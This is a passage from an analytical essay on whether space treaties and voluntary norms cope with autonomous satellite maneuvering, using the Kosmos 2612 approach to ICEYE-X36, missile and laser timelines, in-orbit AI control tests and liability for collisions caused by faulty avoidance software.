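The last part of the approach was faster. Novelly (2026) reported in *Russia nears U.S. satellite, raising alarm about intent* that, according to the tracking company LeoLabs, the two satellites were more than 200 miles (320 km) apart on Thursday and about three miles (5 km) apart on Friday afternoon. Their average closing speed was therefore about 13 km/h. By Sunday, Kosmos 2612 was drifting away.

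ICEYE and the US military therefore had more than four months' notice that Russia was interested in this satellite, 18 days' notice from the first burn of the October approach, and at least two days' notice from the final alignment. None of these periods is short enough to require an automated response. Yet a Ukrainian official told Novelly that the country's military had not been aware of the latest movements, which the trackers had noticed days earlier, although it had heard about similar ones in the spring and summer.

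Knowing how close the satellites came was harder than having enough time to respond. *New image shows Russian approach of U.S. satellite* (Novelly, 2026) includes a picture taken from orbit by the imaging company Vantor, with an estimated separation of 1.02 km, and gives LeoLabs' figure of roughly a third of a mile (about 500 m) for the closest approach. Both figures can be right, because the picture may not show the closest moment. The Insider's *Russian military satellite comes within 26 meters of U.S.-Finnish spacecraft* (2026) took its much smaller figure from the website Orbital Radar. That figure is hard to credit if it came from public catalog orbits, which are often wrong by much more than 26 m after a maneuver. A defensive program set to react at 100 m would have reacted to Orbital Radar's data but not to LeoLabs'.

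The extra days did not reveal what Russia wanted, either. LeoLabs called the approach deliberate and the intent uncertain. Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Novelly: "There is no real understanding of what is hostile, what is escalatory." Software on ICEYE-X36 could have computed an escape maneuver in milliseconds, but it would have been equally unable to determine whether the approach was a threat.

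The essay's "mere seconds" is still partly right. A hostile satellite 500 m away can cover the remaining distance in 50 seconds at 10 m/s, and something it fires could be much faster. No chain of command can respond in 50 seconds. But the operator makes the important decision earlier, when choosing whether to let a satellite stay that close. Aaron Brynildson, who teaches space law at the University of Mississippi, told Novelly that countries generally stay at least six miles (10 km) apart. At Kosmos 2612's average pace, crossing that distance would take about 45 minutes. That is enough time for a person to respond if they already have a plan, a link to their satellite and a capable thruster, but probably not if they only start planning then.

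ICEYE said little except that its constellation "is designed for continuity and resilience". With over 70 satellites, the company may be able to lose one and still supply its customers, a defense that doesn't depend on reaction time. A small imaging satellite also has limited propellant, and each move would disrupt its imaging schedule.

No public information shows whether Russian controllers or onboard software chose Kosmos 2612's burns. The burns were far enough apart in time that controllers could have planned each one. Meduza's *Four Russian military satellites came within 13 kilometers of a radar satellite* found no public information on the satellites' type or purpose, and the researcher Bart Hendrickx told Meduza that they might be a new type.

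### Missiles, lasers and jamming

A missile launched from the ground gives less warning, and the amount depends on the target's altitude. China used such a missile to destroy one of its old weather satellites in low Earth orbit in 2007, and Russia hit a dead Soviet satellite the same way in 2021. A missile with just enough energy to reach 500 km coasts for about six minutes, and a more powerful one gets there sooner. Early-warning satellites can detect the exhaust soon after launch, so people might have five minutes to work out which satellite is the target and act.

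Few militaries could get a considered decision through a chain of command in five minutes. Pre-authorization would speed up the decision, but many satellites in low orbit would gain very little from this because they lack the thrust to move away in time. Moving 1 km in five minutes takes a velocity change of 3.6 m/s, and a 90 kg satellite with a one-newton thruster would have to burn for longer than five minutes to achieve it. The interceptor can also steer to follow the satellite.

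A person would have much more time to respond to a threat to the essay's early-warning satellite. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026) reports a U.S. intelligence judgment that China probably intends to field missiles able to reach geostationary orbit, and cites a 2013 Chinese launch that peaked at 30,000 km. A missile that barely reaches geostationary altitude needs about four hours to get there. Even one launched at escape velocity, fast enough to leave the Earth for good, would take an hour and 40 minutes. The Space Force has an interest in stressing threats, but these travel times follow from ordinary mechanics, and missile designers can do little to shorten them.

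A laser gives a person no time to react, because the beam arrives at the same moment as the first evidence of it. According to the Space Force, China has several ground-based lasers that can disrupt or damage satellite sensors, and Russia has given its Peresvet laser to five missile divisions, where it can hide missile movements by blinding satellites overhead. The useful response is to close a shutter or turn the sensor away, which a simple automatic rule can do without changing the orbit or alarming anyone. People also know the satellite's path days ahead, so if they know where a laser is, they can keep the sensor shut while the satellite passes over it.

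Jamming starts just as abruptly, but the satellite usually survives it and works again when the jammer stops. Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026) describes rampant jamming of GPS. Moving the satellite wouldn't prevent most of it, because the jammers overwhelm receivers on the ground. Engineers can take minutes or hours to change frequencies or find the transmitter. They have less time if jamming cuts the satellite's command link just as another object approaches.

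It is therefore hardest for a person to decide quickly enough when a missile attacks a low-orbit satellite or when a satellite that is already close attacks suddenly. Both are possible, but states do not currently fight this way in space. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026), which summarizes the Secure World Foundation's yearly survey of counterspace weapons, found that only non-destructive means are being used in active conflicts.

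### What software has controlled in orbit

No public demonstration of military autonomy has yet included the decision to maneuver under threat. The one that goes furthest is described in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates neural network control of satellite bus in orbit* (2026). The laboratory trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, uploaded it to a CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard-sized units, and let it turn the spacecraft to the desired orientation within a single orbit without human intervention. People chose the goal, tested the network in simulation and decided when to switch it on.

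The network controlled which way the satellite pointed, and nothing in the announcement suggests that it changed the orbit. The laboratory also flew two kinds of safeguard. Watchdogs detect when the network is nearing a situation that nobody has checked and can switch to a backup. Guardrails intervene when the spacecraft approaches a set limit. Both ran in "shadow mode", which means they recorded what they would have done but could not act. The laboratory did not say how often they would have intervened.

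The defense company Shield AI (2026) announced a longer test in August. Its Hivemind software, which already flew aircraft, ran on a satellite owned by NOVI Space. Over 24 hours, the satellite carried out 189 commands generated by Hivemind, about one every eight minutes. The commands covered what to photograph, where to point and how to manage the battery. Hivemind was coordinating six satellites, five of which were simulated.

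A second program, made by the company Sedaro, approved each command before the satellite carried it out. The companies describe the checking by NOVI's staff only as "operator verification and validation", so it is unclear whether a person could have stopped a command in progress. They also don't say how many commands Sedaro's program rejected. If it approved 189 of 190 proposals, that would suggest a reliable pilot or a lenient checker, while 189 of 1,000 would suggest an unreliable pilot or a strict checker. The announcement mentions no change of orbit and no adversary.

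Exercises have simulated the threat more realistically but revealed less about the software. In July 2026, during a multinational air exercise in Chile, Brazilian and Colombian space centers played the part of a hostile spacecraft approaching DROID-002, a real satellite owned by the company Turion Space. Turion responded with a real burn of more than 1 m/s, according to Air Forces Southern's *Coalition Space Operators Take Center Stage as SALITRE 2026 Breaks New Ground* (2026). A burn of 1 m/s moves a satellite about 130 km along its track in 12 hours but less than 300 m in five minutes, so how far the burn could move DROID-002 depended heavily on how much time Turion had. The account doesn't give that time, or how long coalition observers took to detect the burn. It credits the maneuver to the company and doesn't mention onboard autonomy.

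US Space Command held a larger exercise, Apollo Maneuvers, around the beginning of September, the command's first with live satellites. Gen. Stephen Whiting, who leads the command, had said in August that it would use existing American satellites to practice how to "maneuver for advantage", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Command to Host Live-Fly Advanced Maneuver Exercise*. He did not name the satellites or describe the scenarios. AFCEA's *Space Command Advances Maneuver Warfare During Inaugural Live-Fly Exercise* (2026) adds that the exercise coordinated maneuvers in low, medium and geostationary orbits with allies from a seven-nation force.

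The command's published account covers tactics, refueling and working with allies, but doesn't mention autonomous decisions. People on the ground probably controlled the burns, since that is how the US military runs comparable satellites. Task & Purpose quotes a Defense Department description of GSSAP, the department's geostationary surveillance fleet, as satellites plus a ground segment that controls them. But the command hasn't disclosed which software planned the maneuvers or how long any approval took, and that information would best test the claim that people are too slow.

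### Close approaches by China, Russia and the United States

China has the most varied record of close-approach operations. In 2022, its satellite SJ-21 towed a dead navigation satellite into a disposal orbit. In the second half of 2025, SJ-21 and another Chinese satellite, SJ-25, docked and undocked in what was probably the first refueling in geostationary orbit. Samson and Brett note that China has not commented publicly. In low orbit, China appears to have finished a nearly ten-month demonstration in January 2025, mostly with three satellites and sometimes with four, according to *China's SJ-6 Satellites* from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute. A senior American general described the satellites as practicing tactics.

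Two Russian satellites, Kosmos 2581 and Kosmos 2583, also came within 3 m of each other on April 28, 2026, about 585 km up, according to COMSPOC tracking reported in ARY News' *Russian satellites perform ‘sophisticated’ maneuver* (2026). One of them used its thrusters to hold its position. Onboard software probably handled the last meters, because ground tracking is seldom that accurate and no single station could have tracked the satellites for long. The same is likely true of the Chinese dockings. This kind of software keeps a distance or completes a docking that people have already ordered. Neither country has disclosed whether its software can also choose a target or decide to approach.

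U.S. GSSAP satellites also closely approached three Chinese satellites, TJS-15, TJS-16 and TJS-17, in the period that Samson and Brett cover. That makes it hard to accept Space Scout's description of the ICEYE-X36 episode as the first known close rendezvous with a target that had not consented, though it may be the first in low orbit or the first within a kilometer. Britain and France also flew coordinated approaches with the United States in 2025.

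A survey edited by Samson and Brett counts 13 countries with counterspace programs and, according to Breaking Defense, ranks the arsenals of the United States, Russia and China as the most significant. In September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, said that the United States has "space control weapons" in orbit. According to Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, no American official had said so as plainly before. As they quote it, Meink's statement doesn't specify what the weapons are or who or what can fire them. They are writing about Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, whose interceptors in orbit would have only seconds to act, though their targets would be missiles rather than satellites.

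France, Germany, India and Japan have started or are considering "bodyguard" satellites, which would fly near a valuable satellite to protect it. A bodyguard is already in place when another satellite approaches, so it shortens the response time, but it also adds another maneuvering object at close range whose intentions the approaching satellite's operator has to guess. *Drone warfare in space* (Piesing, 2026) describes a plan by the British startup Shield Space for swarms of up to 100 autonomous CubeSats armed with lasers, at a cost of less than £100 million.

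## What space treaties require when no person chose the maneuver

When one satellite endangers another, the most important binding rules are in the Outer Space Treaty and the 1972 Liability Convention, which determines who pays for damage (both in United Nations, 2002). The three articles most relevant to maneuvers place duties on states and do not mention a pilot, a controller or a command. The question for each article is therefore what a state must know, decide or do, and whether it can do so before the satellite flies.

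### Article VI: responsibility, authorization and supervision

Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, a state bears "international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a company carries them out. This applies even if the state didn't know about a particular maneuver or make any decision about it. The International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024) calls the rule innovative, because under general international law a state isn't usually responsible for what private companies do. The institute's working group concluded that operating a collision-avoidance system as part of a satellite system is a national activity, just as operating the satellite is. The state therefore remains responsible for a company's maneuver when software chose it.

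Article VI also requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party" for private activities. The state grants authorization before the activity starts, and the regulator's decision can cover software as well as hardware. A license could set the probability of collision at which a satellite moves, the data it must have before a burn, and when the operator must switch off automatic avoidance. Article VI does not require anyone to approve individual burns.

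Supervision is harder to settle in advance because it has to continue. But the duty falls on the state, and the flight controller who approves a burn usually works for the operator, so the controller's involvement doesn't determine whether the state is supervising. The treaty doesn't define how closely a state must watch. A regulator could plausibly meet the duty with regular reports, such as the half-yearly maneuver counts that SpaceX gives the FCC, and the power to order changes.

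The obvious weakness of a one-time review at the design stage is that it misses later software updates. If an operator lowers a threshold or retrains a model after the state has issued the license, the satellite no longer behaves as the regulator expected. The most workable reading of Article VI is that the state must keep supervising the decision-making system, including when it changes, but need not review each decision.

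Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires authorization and supervision only for "non-governmental entities". States are responsible for their military satellites and must ensure that they comply with the treaty, but Article VI doesn't require any particular form of oversight for them. The treaty's closest equivalent to an oversight rule therefore leaves out the satellites whose autonomy causes the most concern. Article VIII probably doesn't fill this gap. It says that the state that registers an object retains "jurisdiction and control" over it, which most naturally means legal authority. If it meant the practical ability to operate the satellite, a state would break the treaty whenever a satellite's radio failed.

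The treaty also leaves unclear which state must supervise. According to the International Institute of Space Law, scholars disagree about whether "national" activities are those of a state's nationals, those conducted from its territory, or some combination. The treaty doesn't define the "appropriate" state either, though most scholars think it is at least the one with jurisdiction over the object. On that view, the United States must supervise ICEYE-X36, the satellite that Kosmos 2612 approached, because ICEYE-X36 is on the American registry, even though a Finnish company runs the fleet.

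Autonomy adds a further problem when a firm in one country develops the software that steers another country's satellite. According to the working group, using AI may count as a space activity whenever it supports one, but developing the AI is arguably an activity on Earth, like making solar panels or cameras. If so, the developer's state has no duty under Article VI to supervise the developer, even though its engineers may have made the most important choices about how the satellite behaves. The state that licenses the satellite would have to learn about those choices through the operator.

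### Article IX: due regard and consultation

Article IX applies the duty of due regard to all of a state's activities in space. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega suggest that older bodies of law can help interpret this duty. The law of the sea, for example, covers using signals and maintaining communications to prevent collisions. Before launch, a state can require equivalent measures from satellite operators, such as publishing their satellites' paths, using software that checks each planned burn against other objects, and providing a contact point that other operators can reach.

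The duty also covers how a state behaves after launch. In the OneWeb episode, SpaceX was able to switch off Starlink-1546's automatic avoidance. If nobody had been able to do that, or nobody had answered OneWeb, it would be hard to say the satellite was operating with due regard to OneWeb's interests, even if its calculations were sensible. Due regard may not require a person to choose each burn, but it seems to require some way for others' interests to affect what the satellite does.

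Article IX's more specific duty to consult applies when a state "has reason to believe" that an activity "planned by it or its nationals" would cause potentially harmful interference with other states' peaceful activities in space. The state must then hold "appropriate international consultations" before going ahead. A state that expects to suffer the interference may request consultations. The article sets no deadline and doesn't oblige the two sides to agree.

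"Reason to believe" is a lower standard than knowledge, but it is unclear whose reasons count. A satellite's software may calculate that a burn will take it close to a foreign satellite hours before any person finds out. If data in the satellite's memory counted, a state might have a duty to consult that no official could know about, but never counting such data would let a state avoid the duty by keeping its officials ignorant.

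The Liability Convention offers a possible model for deciding when a state has "reason to believe", under Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, that a maneuver would cause potentially harmful interference. One of the Convention's time limits for claims depends on when a state "could reasonably be expected to have learned of the facts" through due diligence. Article IX has no such wording, but a similar test would make sense there. A state would have reason to believe whatever a diligent regulator would have learned from the operator. Questions at the licensing stage would then matter, because a regulator who never asked how the software behaves could hardly claim later to be surprised by the interference.

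### Has autonomy outrun Article IX?

Ormsbee, who directs the space law program at the US Air Force Academy, argued from four main premises in March 2025 that Article IX is no longer adequate for autonomous satellites.

1. Article IX requires both states and non-state actors to consult before an activity that may interfere harmfully with others.
2. This requirement assumes that operators have time to talk.
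3. Automated systems decide to change a satellite's orbit in a split second, which leaves no time.
4. The resulting maneuvers may themselves be harmful interference.

If all four hold, autonomous satellites may be causing the interference that Article IX is meant to prevent before anyone has a chance to consult. Ormsbee concludes that Article IX risks becoming meaningless unless states update the law.

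The treaty's text contradicts the first premise. Article IX covers activities planned by a state's nationals, including companies, but it requires the "State Party" to do the consulting. SpaceX and OneWeb therefore could not themselves have broken Article IX in 2021, and it isn't clear that their phone calls were consultations under it. This correction partly helps Ormsbee's case, since two foreign ministries would probably have taken longer than the two companies did. It also shifts attention to what governments know, and a government is more likely to learn how a satellite's software works when it issues a license than just before a burn.

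On the second premise, Ormsbee is partly right. The words "planned" and "before proceeding" imply a gap between forming a plan and carrying it out. But the planning can happen long before a warning leads to a burn. An operator plans a constellation, including the software that will steer it, years ahead. At that stage, the operator's state could consult other states about the thresholds, how far in advance the satellites move, and who gives way. The text assumes that somebody planned the activity, but not that somebody planned each burn.

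Consulting early has limits. States can't discuss a danger that none of them foresaw, such as a conjunction with a type of spacecraft that didn't exist when they talked. General assurances about software may also do little for a state that wants to know what one satellite will do tomorrow.

The third premise rests on a confusion between the time software needs to calculate and the time before the satellite acts, as the OneWeb episode showed. Ormsbee's remedy of instantaneous consultation between machines would suit cases with only minutes to spare, but routine collision avoidance generally allows more time.

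The fourth premise has the widest consequences, because without harmful interference there is no duty to consult. The treaty doesn't define the term, but its wording, "would cause potentially harmful interference", suggests that the interference must be likely and the harm only possible. An avoidance maneuver normally makes a collision with the other satellite less likely. It may make the forecasts of uninvolved operators outdated, but it would be hard to argue that every outdated forecast is harmful interference.

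Requiring consultation for each avoidance maneuver would also be unworkable. Starlink satellites alone make more than 1,100 a day, and the US government would have to consult on every one. Either routine avoidance isn't harmful interference, or a state can consult about a whole system at once. In both cases, the speed of each maneuver matters much less than Ormsbee suggests.

Ormsbee's best example is the two maneuvers China's Tiangong space station made to avoid Starlink satellites. Making a crewed station move is a more plausible case of harmful interference. Ormsbee also reports that a Chinese source questioned whether SpaceX was deliberately testing how China would react. But Ormsbee doesn't show that an automatic avoidance maneuver had put either Starlink satellite in the station's way. China would have had the same complaint if a person had chosen the same paths.

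Ormsbee's argument is stronger on the combined effect of several fleets reacting to one another, which can be harmful even if each fleet's maneuvers are harmless on their own. Article IX refers to "an activity or experiment", which fits this problem poorly because the harm may not come from any single state's activity. Ormsbee wants a new definition of harmful interference that includes such cumulative effects. This would be useful even if people approved every burn, but automation makes the problem more pressing because it allows so many burns.

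The main reply to Ormsbee is that states remain bound no matter what steers the satellite. *Outer Space & Use of Force* (Pobjie and Azcárate Ortega, 2024) cites the UN International Law Commission's view that only a state's act matters, not its intention, unless a particular rule includes a mental element. Article VI contains no mental element, so a state can't escape responsibility by showing that no official or employee wanted the maneuver.

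Article IX requires consultation before the activity goes ahead, and licensing a system too fast for consultation doesn't exempt a state from this duty. The state may be unable to operate such a system lawfully when harmful interference is likely, unless it consulted earlier. International law might excuse an emergency burn on grounds of necessity, but a state could hardly rely on that excuse for a whole fleet's normal behavior.

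Ormsbee could answer that a rule is outdated if states can't follow it in practice. That is a fair response to anyone who thinks the law is adequate as long as it applies. The remaining disagreement is over whether early consultation about a system can replace later consultation about a maneuver. The treaty's text allows this reading, but the reading wouldn't carry much weight unless states adopted it in practice.

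### Fault for a collision in orbit

If a satellite causes damage on the ground, the Liability Convention requires the launching state to pay whether or not anyone was careless. If it hits another state's satellite in orbit, Article III makes the launching state liable "only if the damage is due to its fault" or the fault of people for whom it is responsible. A launching state is one that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch.

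Article III of the Liability Convention applies after a collision, when someone has to decide whether the people involved behaved as they should have. It doesn't require a state to do anything at a particular time. The Convention doesn't define fault, so there is no agreed list of precautions that would protect an operator.

Tricco, Almenar and colleagues, in *The protection of AI-based space systems from a data-driven governance perspective*, leave open whether the fault might lie with the software developer's state and whether an AI system should have its own legal personality. Legal personality seems unnecessary for finding fault, because Article III doesn't limit when the fault must have occurred. An engineer can carelessly test software, or a regulator carelessly approve it, years before it causes a collision.

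Good work at the design and licensing stages is therefore strong evidence against fault, but it doesn't rule fault out. An operator that tested its software thoroughly could still be at fault for ignoring an alarm on the day of the collision.

The Convention doesn't cover damage to the launching state's own nationals, so many collisions would fall outside it. If a Starlink satellite launched from Florida hit another American company's satellite, that company would have to rely on American law.

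### A faulty avoidance system hits a working satellite

Bratu and Azcárate Ortega give a hypothetical case that shows how hard it could be to prove fault. A satellite's AI-driven system for avoiding debris malfunctions, either by accident or because of tampering, and miscalculates the path of a nearby piece of debris. The satellite then makes an unnecessary evasive maneuver into the path of a working satellite and hits it.

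Several people or organizations could have contributed to this, and each possibility calls for different evidence.

| Who might be at fault | What they might have done | What could show it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Ignored earlier errors, or let the satellite burn without a separate check | Satellite data, alarms and staff records |
| The developer | Tested too narrowly, or left a known defect in place | Test results, defect reports and training data |
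| The licensing state | Never asked how the system could fail | The license application and later correspondence |
| An outside attacker | Fed the satellite false data | Signs of intrusion, and differences from independent tracking |
| The other satellite's operator | Moved without publishing the new path | Published paths and tracking data |

The malfunction matters less than the fact that the satellite hit a working satellite, whose position other operators could probably have known. The wrong debris estimate explains why the satellite moved, but not why nothing stopped it from moving there. A separate check of the new path against other satellites might have prevented the collision. If the operator had no such check, its fault could lie in that design choice, and the victim's state could argue this without explaining what went wrong inside the AI.

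The case is harder if the operator did have a separate check. Article III covers the fault of persons for whom the launching state is responsible. If a foreign developer caused the error, that state could argue that it isn't responsible for a software company abroad. The victim would then have to show that the operator was careless in choosing or supervising the product. If an attacker caused the error, the launching state could likewise blame the attacker, unless weak security had made the attack easy.

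The operator, the developer or the state defending against the claim holds most of the evidence in the table. Public tracking data can show that the satellite moved, and perhaps that the debris was never a danger, but not what the software received or who saw the alarms. The Convention does little to help a claimant get that information.

A state normally has one year to make a claim after the damage occurs or after it identifies the launching state. This deadline applies even if the state hasn't discovered the cause, so it may have to claim before it knows whether anyone was at fault. The two states then negotiate. If they haven't settled a year after the claimant gives notice that it has submitted its documents, either can request a three-member claims commission. Forming the commission can take six months, and its decision can take another year. If each step took all the time allowed,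 without extensions, the decision would come about three and a half years after the collision.

Even then, the commission's decision binds the two states only if they have agreed that it should; otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith. The commission sets its own procedure, but the Convention gives it no express power to make an operator hand over software or logs.

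If both satellites were maneuvering autonomously, each launching state would have to prove the other's fault, and if neither could, each would bear its own loss. If the collision also damaged a third state's satellite, Article IV would make the first two states jointly liable to the third if either was at fault. They would divide the cost according to their shares of the fault, or equally if nobody could establish those shares.

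This partly answers Ormsbee's complaint that the law doesn't attribute responsibility when autonomous systems interact. The Convention has a default for uncertain cases, but it only covers how to divide what the two states owe a third state. Ormsbee also wants states to be liable for later damage from the debris. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega note that space law has no binding definition of debris, which leaves it unclear whether the Convention covers such damage.

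A learned model could make the investigation harder in two ways. First, investigators can see a neural network's inputs and outputs but may be unable to say why it produced a particular result, whereas they can often trace an error in conventional software to a specific instruction. Second, the model may continue to learn in orbit. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega explain that it may then be impossible to tell whether a decision came from the original design or from something the model learned later.

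Fault is probably harder to establish when a model changes in orbit than when it is opaque but fixed. Investigators who have a fixed model and its inputs can rerun it, changing one input at a time, to find out when it fails. They can also ask whether the developer should have found the failure in testing. Neither step requires a full explanation of the network. If the model changes in orbit, investigators need a copy from just before the collision, which the operator may not have kept.

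Opacity could even help the claimant, because an operator that lets a system steer a satellite without understanding its decisions might have a greater duty to add checks around it. But no treaty establishes this duty and no collision case has set a standard, so lawyers would have to argue from guidelines and common practice. Ormsbee suggests a "reasonable person" standard, which would at least focus the inquiry on what people did. Current constellations avoid some of these difficulties because, as Frakes and colleagues observed, they use conventional algorithms for collision avoidance. Fault in such a system may still be hard to prove, but mainly because outsiders can't get the records.

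### When a malfunction looks like an attack

Such a collision could cause more serious disputes than one over compensation. Massingham and Stephens (2022) warn in *Autonomous Systems, Private Actors, Outer Space and War* that a company's autonomous satellite could accidentally draw its state into an armed conflict.

The UN Charter prohibits states from using force against one another. Under ordinary international law, a state is responsible for a private group's use of force only if it had "effective control" over what the group did. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty appears to set a much lower threshold, because it makes a state responsible for its companies' activities in space whether it controlled them or not. Massingham and Stephens argue that if a private satellite malfunctioned and destroyed another state's satellite, a literal reading of these rules together could make this a use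 of force by a government that neither intended nor knew about it. They regard this result as perverse.

The argument works only if Article VI replaces the ordinary test for questions of force as well as for compensation, which Pobjie and Azcárate Ortega describe as unsettled. A court might well decide that it doesn't, since it would be odd if a rule that makes governments responsible for what their companies do also made it easier for those governments to enter a war by accident. But the wording of Article VI contains no exception for the use of force.

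Even if the malfunction counts as the state's act, it may not count as force. Most scholars think a state violates the prohibition only if it intends to use force, though the British lawyer Ian Brownlie argued that no specific intention was necessary. Pobjie and Azcárate Ortega take a middle position, weighing the means, the physical effects, the gravity of the harm and any hostile or coercive intent, without requiring all of them. A destroyed satellite would be a serious physical effect, but without hostile intent the case for calling it a use of force would be fairly weak. They also find early signs that states care about intent, such as a 2008 draft treaty on space weapons that defined the use of force as "hostile actions" against space objects.

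A state can sometimes excuse a breach of international law by showing that events were beyond its control, which would be a natural defense after a malfunction. According to Pobjie and Azcárate Ortega, a state cannot use this excuse if the maneuver is classified as a prohibited use of force.

Massingham and Stephens consider whether a mistake would fall outside the rules. They quote a commentary from the International Committee of the Red Cross, according to which the law of armed conflict doesn't apply to situations resulting from a mistake, even if a state is responsible for them. This exclusion would cover a satellite that went wrong. They are less sure about a state that allowed an autonomous system into orbit without fail-safes. Such a state made a deliberate choice, so it is difficult to say exactly where its mistake lies. Pobjie and Azcárate Ortega list another unresolved question,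 whether recklessness of this kind could substitute for hostile intent.

If a commander instructs a satellite's software to disable any object that comes within a certain distance, and it does so, the intent is in the instruction. The result wouldn't be a malfunction just because nobody chose the particular target or moment.

A state may use force in self-defense only against an armed attack, a term the International Court of Justice has reserved for the gravest uses of force. The accidental loss of one commercial satellite would probably not qualify, but the loss of a satellite that warns of nuclear missiles might, because the severity of the harm depends partly on the satellite's purpose.

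Given these replies, a court would probably not treat an honest malfunction as an act of war. A government still might in the first few hours, when it would know only that a foreign satellite had fired its thruster and hit one of the government's satellites. The best evidence of a malfunction would be in the other side's records, and the other side would have reason to claim a malfunction even if it had attacked.

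Massingham and Stephens found no state practice on how governments would attribute an autonomous satellite's actions. They recommend stronger national laws and talks between armed forces on how to interpret one another's intentions. They also suggest that states closely assess autonomous systems before launch, even when the law on reviewing new weapons doesn't formally require it. Such an assessment could reduce the chance of a malfunction. If a malfunction still destroyed another state's satellite, the assessment could also help show that the malfunction was genuine, but only if the state responsible for the system were willing to share it with the other government.

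## Whether voluntary norms assume a human decision

Because the space treaties are hard to amend, much of the recent diplomacy on conduct in orbit concerns voluntary norms. These norms are more detailed than the treaties, but their drafters wrote them mostly for human decision-makers.

West and Azcárate Ortega use the political scientist Stephen Krasner's distinction between norms and rules. Norms are standards of behavior defined in terms of rights and obligations, while rules are specific instructions to do or not do something. A flight controller can follow a norm by working out what it requires in a given situation, but conventional flight software needs a rule, so somebody has to turn the norm into one beforehand. If the rule captures the norm's full purpose, nobody has to decide anything at the time of the burn.

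### What the norms call for

In 2019, COPUOS adopted 21 voluntary guidelines for the long-term sustainability of space activities. Under several that relate to maneuvers, states should keep operators' contact details up to date, share information about objects and events in orbit, improve the accuracy of orbit data, and have operators check for conjunctions as long as they control a satellite.

In July 2021, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin issued five tenets of responsible behavior in space to American forces. Forces should operate in a "professional manner" and with due regard for others, limit long-lived debris, avoid harmful interference, keep a "safe separation" and a safe trajectory, and communicate with others to keep space safe and stable. In 2023, US Space Command added more specific behaviors under each tenet, which moved the norms closer to rules.

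Since 2022, the United States and more than 30 other countries have pledged not to carry out destructive tests of missiles launched from Earth against satellites.

A UN working group on preventing an arms race in space has heard proposals on maneuvers and close approaches. In July 2025, Türkiye suggested notification and consultation for high-risk maneuvers, according to *Space Security in Geneva* (Samson and West, 2025). A year later, the Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) called for prior notice of maneuvers and close approaches "where possible". It also asked states to refrain from "non-consensual and uncoordinated" close-approach operations. The Philippines told the same session that reliable and timely notifications are part of due regard, according to its space agency, PhilSA.

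| What the norm calls for | What it requires | Could software comply? | What would need rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for conjunctions (UN guidelines) | A result | Yes, and it already does | Little; the check should include burns that software may make by itself |
| Share contact details and orbit data (UN guidelines) | A conversation | Partly; it can publish a path | The contact must be able to change what the satellite does |
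| Keep a "safe separation" (US tenets) | A result | Yes, once it has numbers | Add a distance, a duration, and which satellite must move away |
| Act in a "professional manner" (US tenets) | A state of mind and supervision | Not by itself | List what the operator must do before and after burns |
| Limit long-lived debris (US tenets) | A result | Largely | Little |
| Communicate for safety (US tenets) | A conversation | Partly; it can send notices | Say when notice is due if no one planned the burn |
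| No destructive missile tests (pledges) | A result and a purpose | Yes | Cover firing by mistake as well as testing |
| Notify and consult on high-risk maneuvers (Türkiye) | A conversation | It can notify, but consulting takes someone who can change the plan | Define "high-risk" |
| No close approach without consent (Secure World Foundation) | A result and a conversation | Yes, if it has a list of who has consented | Define "close", and say how long consent lasts |
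| No threats of force against satellites (UN talks) | A state of mind, and how others read it | No | Replace or supplement with a list of visible acts |

The test pledges cover only missile launches made for the purpose of testing, which a government decides on long in advance. If an automated missile-defense system mistook a satellite for a warhead and destroyed it, the debris would be just as dangerous as debris from a test, yet the state could truthfully say it had not conducted one. A promise never to destroy a satellite with a missile would close this gap, but it would also rule out doing so in war, which goes well beyond what these states have promised.

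A narrower wording might work, in which states promise that no automatic system will fire at an object that is going to stay in orbit. This would normally cover satellites but not warheads, which fall back to Earth within the hour. Software can check whether an object will stay in orbit, though the accuracy of the result would depend on its tracking data.

### Turning "safe separation" into a distance

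Suppose states agreed that a satellite must stay at least 10 km from another operator's satellite unless it has permission. The space lawyer Brynildson described roughly this distance as usual practice. Taken literally, the rule would fail in low Earth orbit, where satellites routinely pass closer than that. Two satellites crossing at an angle of 60 degrees pass at about 7.6 km/s, so even one that flies straight through the middle of the other's 10 km zone is inside it for less than three seconds. Operators already manage these passes using the probability of collision.

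Kosmos 2612 approached ICEYE-X36 at an average of about 13 km/h, and at that speed it would take an hour and a half to cross the same zone. A time limit, such as a maximum of one minute within 10 km of another satellite, therefore separates ordinary traffic from a close-approach operation.

Software would also have to allow for tracking errors. If the distance between the two satellites is uncertain by 1 km (one standard deviation) and the software aims for exactly 10 km, it will be too close about half the time. If it aims for 13 km, the chance of being too close falls to about one in 740, assuming the errors follow a normal distribution. After an unannounced maneuver, the uncertainty might grow to 10 km, and the software would have to aim for 40 km to keep the chance that low.

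A satellite 12 km from another and drifting toward it at half a meter per second complies with the rule, but if its thruster fails, it will enter the 10 km zone in a little over an hour. The software should therefore check each planned path twice, once with the thruster working and once with it out of action for the next day or so. The US tenet covers trajectory as well as separation, which is consistent with such a check.

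None of this requires a person to approve the burn. But people have to choose the distance, the time limit and the acceptable chance of error, and they could choose badly. Regulators could find reasonable numbers through a regulatory sandbox, in which they relax some requirements so that companies can test a technology under controlled conditions. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega point to a British sandbox from 2024, in which the government funded Astroscale, ClearSpace and D-Orbit to test close-approach technology.

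The rule must also specify which satellite has to restore the distance. If one satellite approaches another, both are within 10 km, and software that simply keeps its distance would make the target use propellant to move away. It would be fairer to put the duty on the satellite whose maneuver closed the gap. Trackers can take days to work out which satellite moved, but if paths were published, an operator could show that its satellite had kept to its path and wasn't the one that approached.

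A distance rule covers collisions and crowding well, but not everything that makes a nearby satellite worrying. A satellite could wait 11 km from an early-warning satellite for three months without breaking the rule, even though lasers and jammers can work from much farther away.

### Professional and threatening conduct

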